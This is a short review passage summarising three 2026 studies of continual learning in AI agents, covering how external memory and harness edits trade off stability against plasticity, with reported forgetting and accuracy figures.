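Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTCL*, built a benchmark to test whether agents reuse what they store. Some of its task sequences are designed so that earlier solutions, evidence or procedures are useful later, while others don't guarantee this. Across coding, research and language tasks, the linked sequences distinguished much better between memory designs, mainly in their plasticity. On the unlinked sequences and on held-out tasks, memory often helped little and sometimes made agents perform worse. So, at least in the designs they tested, external memory didn't remove the tension between learning new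 things and keeping old knowledge.

*Continual Learning Bench* (2026) measures stability as the gain on the first example of a new variant of a task, and plasticity as further gains within that variant. The most stable system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad, adapted less well to new information. Agents that kept past attempts in the prompt adapted fastest, along with the coding agent Claude Code.

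A single setting can produce the same trade-off even when the weights don't change. *Harness Continual Learning* (2026) kept Qwen3.6-27B frozen and edited the material around it over four reasoning tasks, limiting how much an edit could reduce performance on earlier tasks. Forgetting was 1.27% under a strict limit and 7.87% under a looser one, but the looser limit gave the best final average, 66.15%, because the system adapted better to the new tasks.
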